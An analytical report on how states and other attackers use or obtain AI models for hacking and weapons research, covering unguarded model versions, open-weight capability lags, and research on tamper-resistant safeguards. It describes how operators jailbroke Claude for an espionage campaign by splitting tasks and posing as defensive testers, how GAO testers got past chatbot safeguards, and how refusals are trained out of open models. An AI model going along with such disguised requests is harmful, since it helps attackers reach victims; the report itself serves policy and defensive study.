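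The dispute was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

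Michael held to his position in a television interview on 20 November, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) transcribes in part. He called Anthropic's products "definitely supply chain risks" and complained that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, far more than the two uses in the court's account. He also said the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities", although the same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

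For premise 1, the motive that the case exposed matters more than the legal result. A defence ministry that cannot inspect a supplier's training has to trust that the supplier has not put its own limits into the model. If it lacks that trust, it has a reason to do more of the training itself.

### The NSA and Mythos

Despite the Pentagon's ban, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses Mythos, the cybersecurity model that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. The NSA, which collects foreign communications and also attacks foreign networks, is part of the department that had just blacklisted Anthropic.

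The Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to guide its use and customise it. TechSpot, Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* all repeat this report and don't independently confirm it. The phrase "offensive cyber operations" covers a wide range of activity, and according to TechSpot, it was unclear whether the agency had used Mythos in live campaigns or whether the engineers had taken part in any. A person close to the arrangement said only that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

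The New York Times, citing current and former officials, reported more cautiously that the NSA was testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer adds that the agency has permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One former official who left recently said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

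Two newspapers with separate sources agree that the NSA has used Mythos for offensive work of some kind. Neither says whether the agency has used it to steal anything or damage any system, or how many of the model's refusals Anthropic removed. But an agency can hardly test a model's ability to enter foreign networks if the model refuses such tasks.

The officials had good reason to think Mythos was powerful. In *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, Constantin (2026) cites an American official who said the model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. This was a defensive red-team exercise, in which the government's own testers play the attacker. But finding a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it, and an agency that can find flaws in its own classified systems can try to find them in somebody else's.

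### Versions with fewer safeguards

Companies now treat reduced safeguards almost as a separate product, and intelligence agencies are not the only recipients. In June 2026, Anthropic published a joint system card, which describes abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

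OpenAI makes a similar distinction within a single model. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI said in its announcement that it planned to widen access and apply less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. The Next Web reported that month that the UK government's AI Security Institute had already tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

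These are the companies' own statements or reports of official tests, so there is little doubt that the less guarded versions exist. Their stated purposes are defence and evaluation. A security firm can't easily check whether a flaw is dangerous with a model that refuses to write the attack, and an evaluator can't measure what a model can do if it declines the task. The same version would also suit an attacker, and only the company's choice of customers keeps attackers from getting it. The range of customers can widen quickly. Anthropic had presented Mythos as a defensive tool, but within months the NSA, whose work includes breaking into foreign networks, was using it.

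The company may still monitor requests from customers of these programmes. A government that runs the model on classified networks avoids even this monitoring, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov.

### Zhipu and the Chinese military

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models, with an annex on "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force" and another that is classified. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is a Beijing company that publishes open-weight models. The Cyberspace Force is the arm of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) responsible for network warfare.

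The chairmen's foreword focuses on what Zhipu's newest model can do. It cites an unnamed American AI developer, which reported in September that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. It also cites the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, which identified the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Anyone can download the model, so the PLA can use it without a special relationship with Zhipu.

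Both citations support a claim about ability, but showing military use requires different evidence. The investigation was mainly about how American businesses adopt Chinese models. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, but these companies know little about the PLA. The committees also received classified briefings, which outsiders cannot check. Even a well-documented tie between Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force would show only that the force had an opportunity to use the model in an attack. Proving that it did would require something like a captured tool or an intrusion that investigators had traced to the model.

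John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, has made a similar claim about another developer. In a letter the committee published, he described DeepSeek as "now integrated into People's Liberation Army (PLA) systems". Those systems could be anything from logistics to targeting.

The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute* describes a 2018–2021 research project involving four of Zhipu's founders. One of the funders was an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, says has "very strong ties" to China's main spy agency. The project used social media to spot events and map people's connections, and it included a database of "China-related key persons". This surveillance research took place well before today's models. MI5's alert about the institute did not mention Zhipu, and it is unclear what the founders knew about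 the institute's alleged ties.

The United States restricted Zhipu's access to American technology in 2025 over allegations that it had helped China's military with AI research. Zhipu said at the time that the decision "lacked factual basis". The company did not answer questions about the spy-linked institute. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China "advocates AI for good". These responses came before the committees' report and do not address the annex.

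The PLA has very likely experimented with models as capable and freely available as Zhipu's, but this is an inference from access and motive. There is much less public evidence of the Chinese military using an unguarded model in attacks than of American use of Mythos.

### Spies who used a guarded model

The best-documented state-linked attack with AI used an ordinary commercial product. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and assessed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

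The operators connected Claude to standard hacking tools. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign, including scanning networks, writing exploit code and sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. The operators jailbroke Claude by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and telling it that it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

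The group took a considerable risk by using Claude, because doing so exposed its targets and methods to an American company. It also had to deceive the model to get help. This would have been a strange choice if the group had owned an unguarded model of equal quality. The simplest explanation is that in September 2025 it had no such model, or that whatever it had was worse at this kind of work. But a state might also prefer a foreign commercial product to keep its own tools secret, or one contractor might lack access to a model that another part of the government has. Anthropic can also see only the attackers who use Claude, so its reports leave out spies who run a private model.

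A later case supports the same conclusion. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, summarises an Anthropic report on operators whom the company suspected of working in line with the Chinese government (HRIC, 2026). Between December 2025 and August 2026, they used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong practitioners. They also gathered floor plans of religious buildings. Refusals are a weaker obstacle to this kind of intelligence analysis than to hacking, because a request to summarise somebody's public posts can look harmless. Even so, the operators sent sensitive work to an American company when they could have downloaded a capable Chinese model.

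Other attackers have used open models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attackers who breached several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The foreword does not attribute the breaches to a state.

The Claude cases weaken the claim that guardrails on commercial models are irrelevant to well-resourced actors. The guardrails did not stop GTG-1002 from breaking in, but they slowed it, exposed it and ended its access. How long they continue to have this effect depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. GTG-1002 chose Claude a year before the reported release of an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview, and a group planning the same campaign today would have less reason to risk using Claude.

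### Who could train one from scratch?

A state that wanted to avoid both foreign companies and secondhand weights would have to train its own model. Training a leading system already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost is rising. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a 2024 paper by researchers at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and would exceed a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. These estimates spread the price of the chips over their useful life, so a state that starts with no chips would need far more money at the outset.

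Rich states can afford to build such models, given that a single new American destroyer costs over two billion dollars. Chips and people are harder to obtain than money. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that American experts estimate China is six months or less behind in the most advanced models but probably years behind in making the semiconductors that power them. The House committees' chairmen argue that even the six-month gap has closed in some areas, especially cybersecurity, though they attribute much of China's progress to copying the outputs of American models. The United States and China are currently the only countries whose companies clearly train models near the frontier, and both governments can buy from, direct or pressure those companies.

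This makes a secret state-run training project less attractive. The Pentagon has spent 2026 recruiting several commercial suppliers, and Michael said the department's mistake had been to rely on only one. An official told the New York Times that the military had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. A government laboratory building its own model would struggle to match that pace. But people with access to a new model can't always make good use of it. One official told Vincent that work which took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription, because GenAI.mil did not let staff build agents or connect the model to their email.

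Public evidence shows governments obtaining commercial models with fewer restrictions, and at least one government trying such a model against foreign networks. None of it shows a state training a frontier model from scratch for attack. The evidence may still be enough for premise 1, because a leading company's model without its cyber refusals is likely to be more useful to an attacker than a weaker model the state built itself.

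### What secrecy hides

What the public knows about American practice comes largely from Anthropic's lawsuit, which put the terms of its government contracts into court records, and from officials who disagreed about the ban and talked to reporters. No comparable lawsuit has revealed what OpenAI, Google or xAI supply to the Pentagon. China's military does not litigate against its suppliers in open court, so a simple comparison of the two countries is misleading.

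Adapting an existing model for attack is easier to hide than training a frontier model. Outsiders can sometimes detect the chips and electricity that a frontier training run needs, but they cannot tell what the model is for. Adaptation takes far less hardware, and a military could do it inside a classified building without leaving any trace that satellites or customs checks would detect. Victims may discover an intrusion without learning that the attacker used a model, let alone which model or whether it still had guardrails.

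Secrecy also hides failures. If an intelligence agency's model attacked the wrong network or exceeded its instructions, the agency would have strong reasons to keep it secret. Companies have disclosed such accidents with their own models, but nobody outside government can say how often they happen with classified ones.

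## What do open-weight models put within reach?

Secrecy is much less of an obstacle to studying open-weight models, because anyone can download them and measure their abilities and the strength of their refusals without a government's permission. In 2026 tests, the best open models were only months behind the best closed ones, and their refusals were often patchy and easy to remove. There is less evidence on how much extra harm this makes possible, and most of it concerns criminals and novices rather than states.

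### Months behind the frontier

The capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and a follower reaching it. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged by four months on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day in the period, it took the open model with the highest score so far and found the last date when the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time since that date was that day's lag. On any given day, the best open model was about 8 points behind, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

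The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the data, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it outscored its rival in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule favours open models, because it can treat one as level with a rival that has a higher score. The difference could matter for a model such as Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). If Epoch had required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

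The true lag may be even longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Companies with closed models also keep some of their best ones unreleased. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often rent open models from hosting companies that may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

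Government tests of GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, show how much the choice of benchmark matters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own rented servers. It judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. These are some of its scores, in per cent:

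| Model | Fixing faults in software (public test) | Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | Building attacks on a browser engine (public test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 38.1 |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 came within six points of GPT-5.5 on the public software test but scored little more than half as high as GPT-5.5 on the private one. Zhipu had ranked the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test whose answers could not have leaked into its training data.

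### The lag in hacking

A model's general ability is a poor guide to how much it helps an attacker, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models. In earlier internal tests, AISI found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

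The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as attacking a website or working out how a program operates. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest normally require at least ten years in the field. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

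The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. One range has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models for hacking.

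AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The ranges also have no defenders trying to remove the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Its findings cover only hacking and can't be used to estimate how far open models lag in biology.

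Open-weight models are also cheaper for the attacker. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

In April 2026, shortly before these tests, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first newer model to provide a test of this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI in which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at building attacks.

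Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and spent the time testing and strengthening its controls. In Zhipu's own results, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 was level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting vulnerabilities, scoring 84.5 per cent against 83.8 on one benchmark. It was much worse at exploiting them, completing 130 attack-building tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

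On the browser-engine test in the table above, Zhipu reports 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because Zhipu and CAISI may have run the test differently, but it fits the claim, cited by the House committees' chairmen, that Zhipu's newest model is comparable to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI gives a more cautious estimate in *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. In October 2026 it put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking, which gives little sign that the gap is still closing.

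None of these figures measures danger directly. The danger from a model six months behind the frontier depends on what frontier models can do, and today's may be capable enough that such a model is harmful. Later in October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. An intruder who can do that has little need for the best model, though the lag still gives defenders months to prepare.

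### Counting models without safeguards

Removing an open model's refusals was already cheap, and it has become even easier. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, produced by NPR, May 2026) that the job once needed a senior data scientist. He thinks anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it.

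The same article counts over 6,000 models on Hugging Face that people had modified with one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. This growth is good evidence that removing safeguards has become easy and popular. The count is a poor guide to how many people use the modified models, because one original model can appear many times in different sizes and formats, and some uploads may have almost no users. It also leaves out models that people modified by other means or never shared.

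People make models without guardrails for various reasons. Schwartz says they are useful for catching criminals and for security research, and the police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Some users resent that a handful of companies decide what a model may discuss. Evidence of harmful use is mostly anecdotal. For example, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" model. Security consultants quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) found people on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it is to get around GLM-5.2's restrictions.

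SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day scan of the internet by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys for machines with a common program for running open models at home or at work. The program normally accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on, but its owner can open it to the internet. The scan found 175,108 machines exposed this way in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

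Models on at least 201 machines had standard written instructions that explicitly removed the guardrails. That is about one machine in 870, but the researchers call it a lower bound because they could not see every machine's instructions. According to a Reuters report on the scan, carried by Newsmax, instructions were visible for roughly a quarter of the models, and the researchers thought 7.5 per cent of those could enable harm. The 7.5 per cent figure covers a much broader category, since instructions can invite misuse without mentioning guardrails.

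Neither number covers models with altered weights, which is a serious gap. A model that has lost its refusals through further training doesn't need to be told to ignore them, so it could look normal in this scan. The scan also finds only machines that their owners have left open to the internet, so it would miss careful criminals and classified government networks.

Most of the exposed machines ran fairly weak models. The most common families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2, and the most common size was between 8 and 14 billion weights, small enough for ordinary hardware. CAISI needed data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. The unguarded models that are easiest to find are therefore mostly not the ones that come within months of the frontier. But an attacker with little money can send requests to the exposed machines without an account or a bill, while the owner pays for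 the electricity.

### What does removing refusals add?

An unguarded model is more dangerous than a guarded one only if it gives an attacker something that the guarded one would have withheld. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a comparison by Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers and other clients. In September 2026, the company put 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack, from reconnaissance to data theft, and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each was a single message with no follow-up. Another AI model judged the replies, marking a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

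Of the six models, an open-weight one had the highest violation rate, at 44 per cent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model was below 16 per cent, and the two best were below 1 per cent.

This test uses the company's own prompts and measures compliance more than ability. A judge can find a reply specific enough to act on without knowing whether the attack would work, so a mediocre model that answers everything would get the worst score. The test also covered the open model only as published, and stripping out its refusals would presumably raise the 44 per cent a good deal.

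Refusal rates also depend on how obvious a request's purpose is. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working exploits in ten tasks with no stated malicious intent. An attacker who avoids saying what the exploit is for may not need to modify this model.

Guarded chatbots can also fail. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports undercover tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO staff tried to plan violent attacks with Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, using two of the chatbots for a mass-casualty scenario and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced usable information in under 12 hours, including methods and specific targets. GAO checked the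 plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

In all four tests, the safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but GAO bypassed them with common techniques. The tests are too few to give a failure rate, and they don't show how much longer the planning would have taken with a search engine and a library. But they do make the contrast in Scale AI's figures less reassuring, because a closed model that almost never gives a harmful answer to one message may still give one to somebody who keeps trying.

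For this kind of planning, an unguarded model may help its user more through privacy than through knowledge, because no company can detect the user the way Anthropic detected GTG-1002.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Testing a published model only as released underestimates how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find the upper limit of that danger by making the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This adversary could not build such a model from scratch but could train a finished one much further.

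The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Afterwards it declined almost none of them and kept its scores on general science questions. They then trained it in biology, using a web browser, specialist data and exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols. They trained it in hacking with security competition puzzles that require breaking into a system, and tested it on harder puzzles and five simulated networks.

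They compared the result with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse, and with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the team's four biology tests and lost on the others. It could not match human experts at correcting protocols. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, ran four further tests and found the model about equal to o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It remained behind o3 at hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field, even with OpenAI's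 own training methods, and the company then released gpt-oss.

Removing refusals improves a model's answers a great deal only when the model already has the relevant knowledge. On a test that asked for long written answers about biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused. After the modification, it outscored the human experts. Tests that contained nothing obviously harmful triggered few refusals, so any gain on them had to come from training the model on more biology.

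OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, which is a reason for some caution, although it published comparisons that others can check. It did not modify the rival open models, so it probably understated what an attacker could already do with them. All of these tests measure answers to questions or success at exercises, rather than harm.

Newer models have made the study's reassuring result out of date. On Epoch's general index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, passed o3 within nine months of the study, without anyone training it to be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best models struggled with long hacking operations, but GLM-5.2 now gets about a third of the way through AISI's 32-step attack. When the study appeared, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as "High" in biology. If open models trail closed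 ones in biology by about as much as they do elsewhere, they should have reached that level by now, though this is an inference because the lag estimates cover only general ability and hacking. Anyone who repeated the experiment with GLM-5.3 would start from a far more capable model than the study did.

### Novices in a laboratory

A model that answers biology questions well doesn't necessarily make its user competent at a laboratory bench. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning novices to do practical work in synthetic biology with or without help from language models. It is the largest public trial of its kind, as earlier hands-on studies either had ten participants or fewer or were brief. The team registered its plans before seeing the results and had independent judges assess the work.

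Access to the models made no significant difference on the trial's main measure. This counts against the assumption that high benchmark scores translate directly into dangerous skills. It is also a reason for caution about the fine-tuning experiment that Nielsen cites, because people who get more helpful answers from a model may still fail to carry out an experiment successfully.

The trial's null result does not rule out a modest benefit. The trial also tested models from mid-2025. Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than the best models of July 2025. The trial is therefore a fair guide to how much open models could help novices at the beginning of 2026, but a weaker guide to how much they can help now.

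The trial's result also doesn't apply to hacking. In a laboratory, a person has to handle the cells and equipment, whereas a model connected to the right software can carry out much of a network intrusion itself, as Claude did for GTG-1002.

### Weak actors and well-resourced ones

Open models have removed much of the protection that refusals once gave against individuals and small criminal groups. Such people are still limited, mostly by skill and hardware. The strongest open models need expensive machines, and someone with little knowledge of networks may not know what to do with a working exploit. The limits look even stronger in biology, at least on the evidence of mid-2025.

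Most of this evidence has little to do with states. An intelligence agency has no reason to upload its modified models to Hugging Face or leave its servers open to a scan. It hardly matters to the agency whether a published model refuses half of all harmful requests or nearly all of them, because it can remove the refusals. A trial with novices cannot show how much a model would help the trained biologists a weapons programme hires.

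The lag estimates set a minimum for what states can obtain. Whatever its relations with AI companies, any government with suitable computers can have an unguarded model about as good at hacking as the best closed model of roughly half a year earlier. It can also train that model further on its own secret tools and stolen data. Of these tests, only the gpt-oss study modeled an attacker with millions to spend, and the extra training produced specific improvements but did not take the model far past the frontier. A large state could spend far more, so this is weak evidence about the most it could achieve.

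The United States gains least from open-weight models because its agencies already have access to closed models such as Mythos. China has its own companies near the frontier. Open weights make a bigger difference to a government that employs skilled hackers but has no leading AI company. Such a government could not have trained GLM-5.3, and no American company would have supplied it with Mythos. By the autumn of 2026, it could download a model that turned browser fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

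## Can safeguards be built into a model so that they cannot be removed?

Casper and colleagues point out that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer who publishes weights can only hope to make removing them harder. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training or editing it takes to remove a model's safeguards or restore an ability that its developer withheld, and it varies enormously. Some safeguards wear off when a user retrains the model for an innocent purpose. The best so far have held up, though not perfectly, against an attacker's training on the equivalent of a couple of thousand books.

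### Why refusals come off so easily

Refusal training teaches a model not to use an ability but doesn't remove the ability. This is why OpenAI could turn gpt-oss, which scored zero on tests of biological threats, into a model that outscored human experts.

To answer questions about microbiology, a model needs facts and connections from a huge number of documents. To refuse them, it only needs to recognise the type of request and begin its reply with an apology, so a small set of examples can teach or erase that habit. Users can even weaken it by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu, cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's safeguards.

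### What would count as success?

According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a safeguard on an open-weight model is effective only if it is costly to remove. That cost can be judged against the cost of building the same ability from scratch. If the two are about equal, the safeguard has fully succeeded, because downloading the model saves the attacker almost nothing. A safeguard that costs less to remove may still stop people who can't afford to remove it.

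Researchers rarely measure the cost of removing safeguards in money. They usually count training steps (small adjustments to the weights, each made after a batch of examples) or tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes). Casper and colleagues warn that an attack lasting thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They don't know whether attackers would find it harder to obtain suitable training data.

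Results from different laboratories are also hard to compare because each chooses its own attacks and measure of damage. *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to fix this with a common set of tests, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models using nine kinds of tampering. Companies seldom publish tampering tests before releasing a model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had done so.

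### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR, an early defence by Tamirisa and colleagues, repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model towards the forbidden ability, then adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks achieve less. The hope is that a real attacker will also make little progress.

Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Outside testers have found much less resistance, and the best result of theirs that Casper and colleagues could find was a model that withstood several hundred training steps. One likely reason is that these methods train models against a narrow class of attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one.

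TAR also damaged the models it was meant to protect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier evaluations in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing noticeably less fluent and harmed abilities it was not meant to affect. The paper leaves TAR out of its comparison because the method took a lot of computation to run and easily went wrong.

### Unlearning

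Unlearning is an attempt to remove the dangerous knowledge itself from a finished model. Researchers train the model until it does badly on questions that test for that knowledge, check that it still does well on everything else, and then measure how much retraining it takes to bring the knowledge back.

Removing a model's safeguards usually takes very little effort. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite studies that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. That is too few to teach a model a whole science, which suggests that these methods mostly hide knowledge rather than delete it.

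O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method called circuit breaking on models with 6.9 billion weights. It scrambles a model's internal calculations when they start to represent the forbidden topic. At first it worked well. The models did badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and lost little general ability. But the protection quickly wore off when the team trained the models further on unrelated encyclopedia text. A company that trained such a model further on its own paperwork could remove the protection without noticing.

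Other researchers have proposed teaching models false beliefs about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals receives wrong instructions. Casper and colleagues say these beliefs don't yet carry over reliably from one situation to another, and that it may be impossible to remove some kinds of knowledge thoroughly after pretraining.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

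Developers can filter texts on a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data, so they don't have to remove the knowledge later. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject instead of uncovering knowledge it already contains.

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. To filter the training data, they flagged any document containing two or more words from a list associated with dangerous biology. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they discarded every flagged document in the main body of data, about 8 per cent of documents. Only the milder of their two filters used a small language model to identify and keep harmless flagged documents, such as advice to cover your mouth when you cough, and only in a smaller batch of high-quality text at the end of training. Filtering took less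 than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models could not see the possible answers, the filtered ones did no better than chance. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models' scores rose but, according to O'Brien's (2026) summary of the work, stayed well below an unfiltered model's. Filtering was more than ten times as resistant as the post-training defences in the comparison.

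The result is still far from full success. The attacker trained the model on only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, which took a tiny fraction of the computing used to build the model. The experiment also doesn't show how much more training would have closed the gap.

The models were also small. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Larger models may need more thorough filtering if they learn more from each document the filter misses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* gives some reassurance. It tested models with between 35 million and 3 billion weights after viral proteins were removed from their training data. The filtering made the models worse at tasks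 involving viral proteins, especially the larger models, but they did as well as before on other proteins.

Companies' results with filtering conflict. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss, whereas O'Brien says Anthropic got results similar to his own. The difference is hard to explain because developers often don't publish how much they filtered out.

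### Ignorant models that can still read

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues showed this by putting the missing material in the prompt, as a user might with a textbook or a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied that material.

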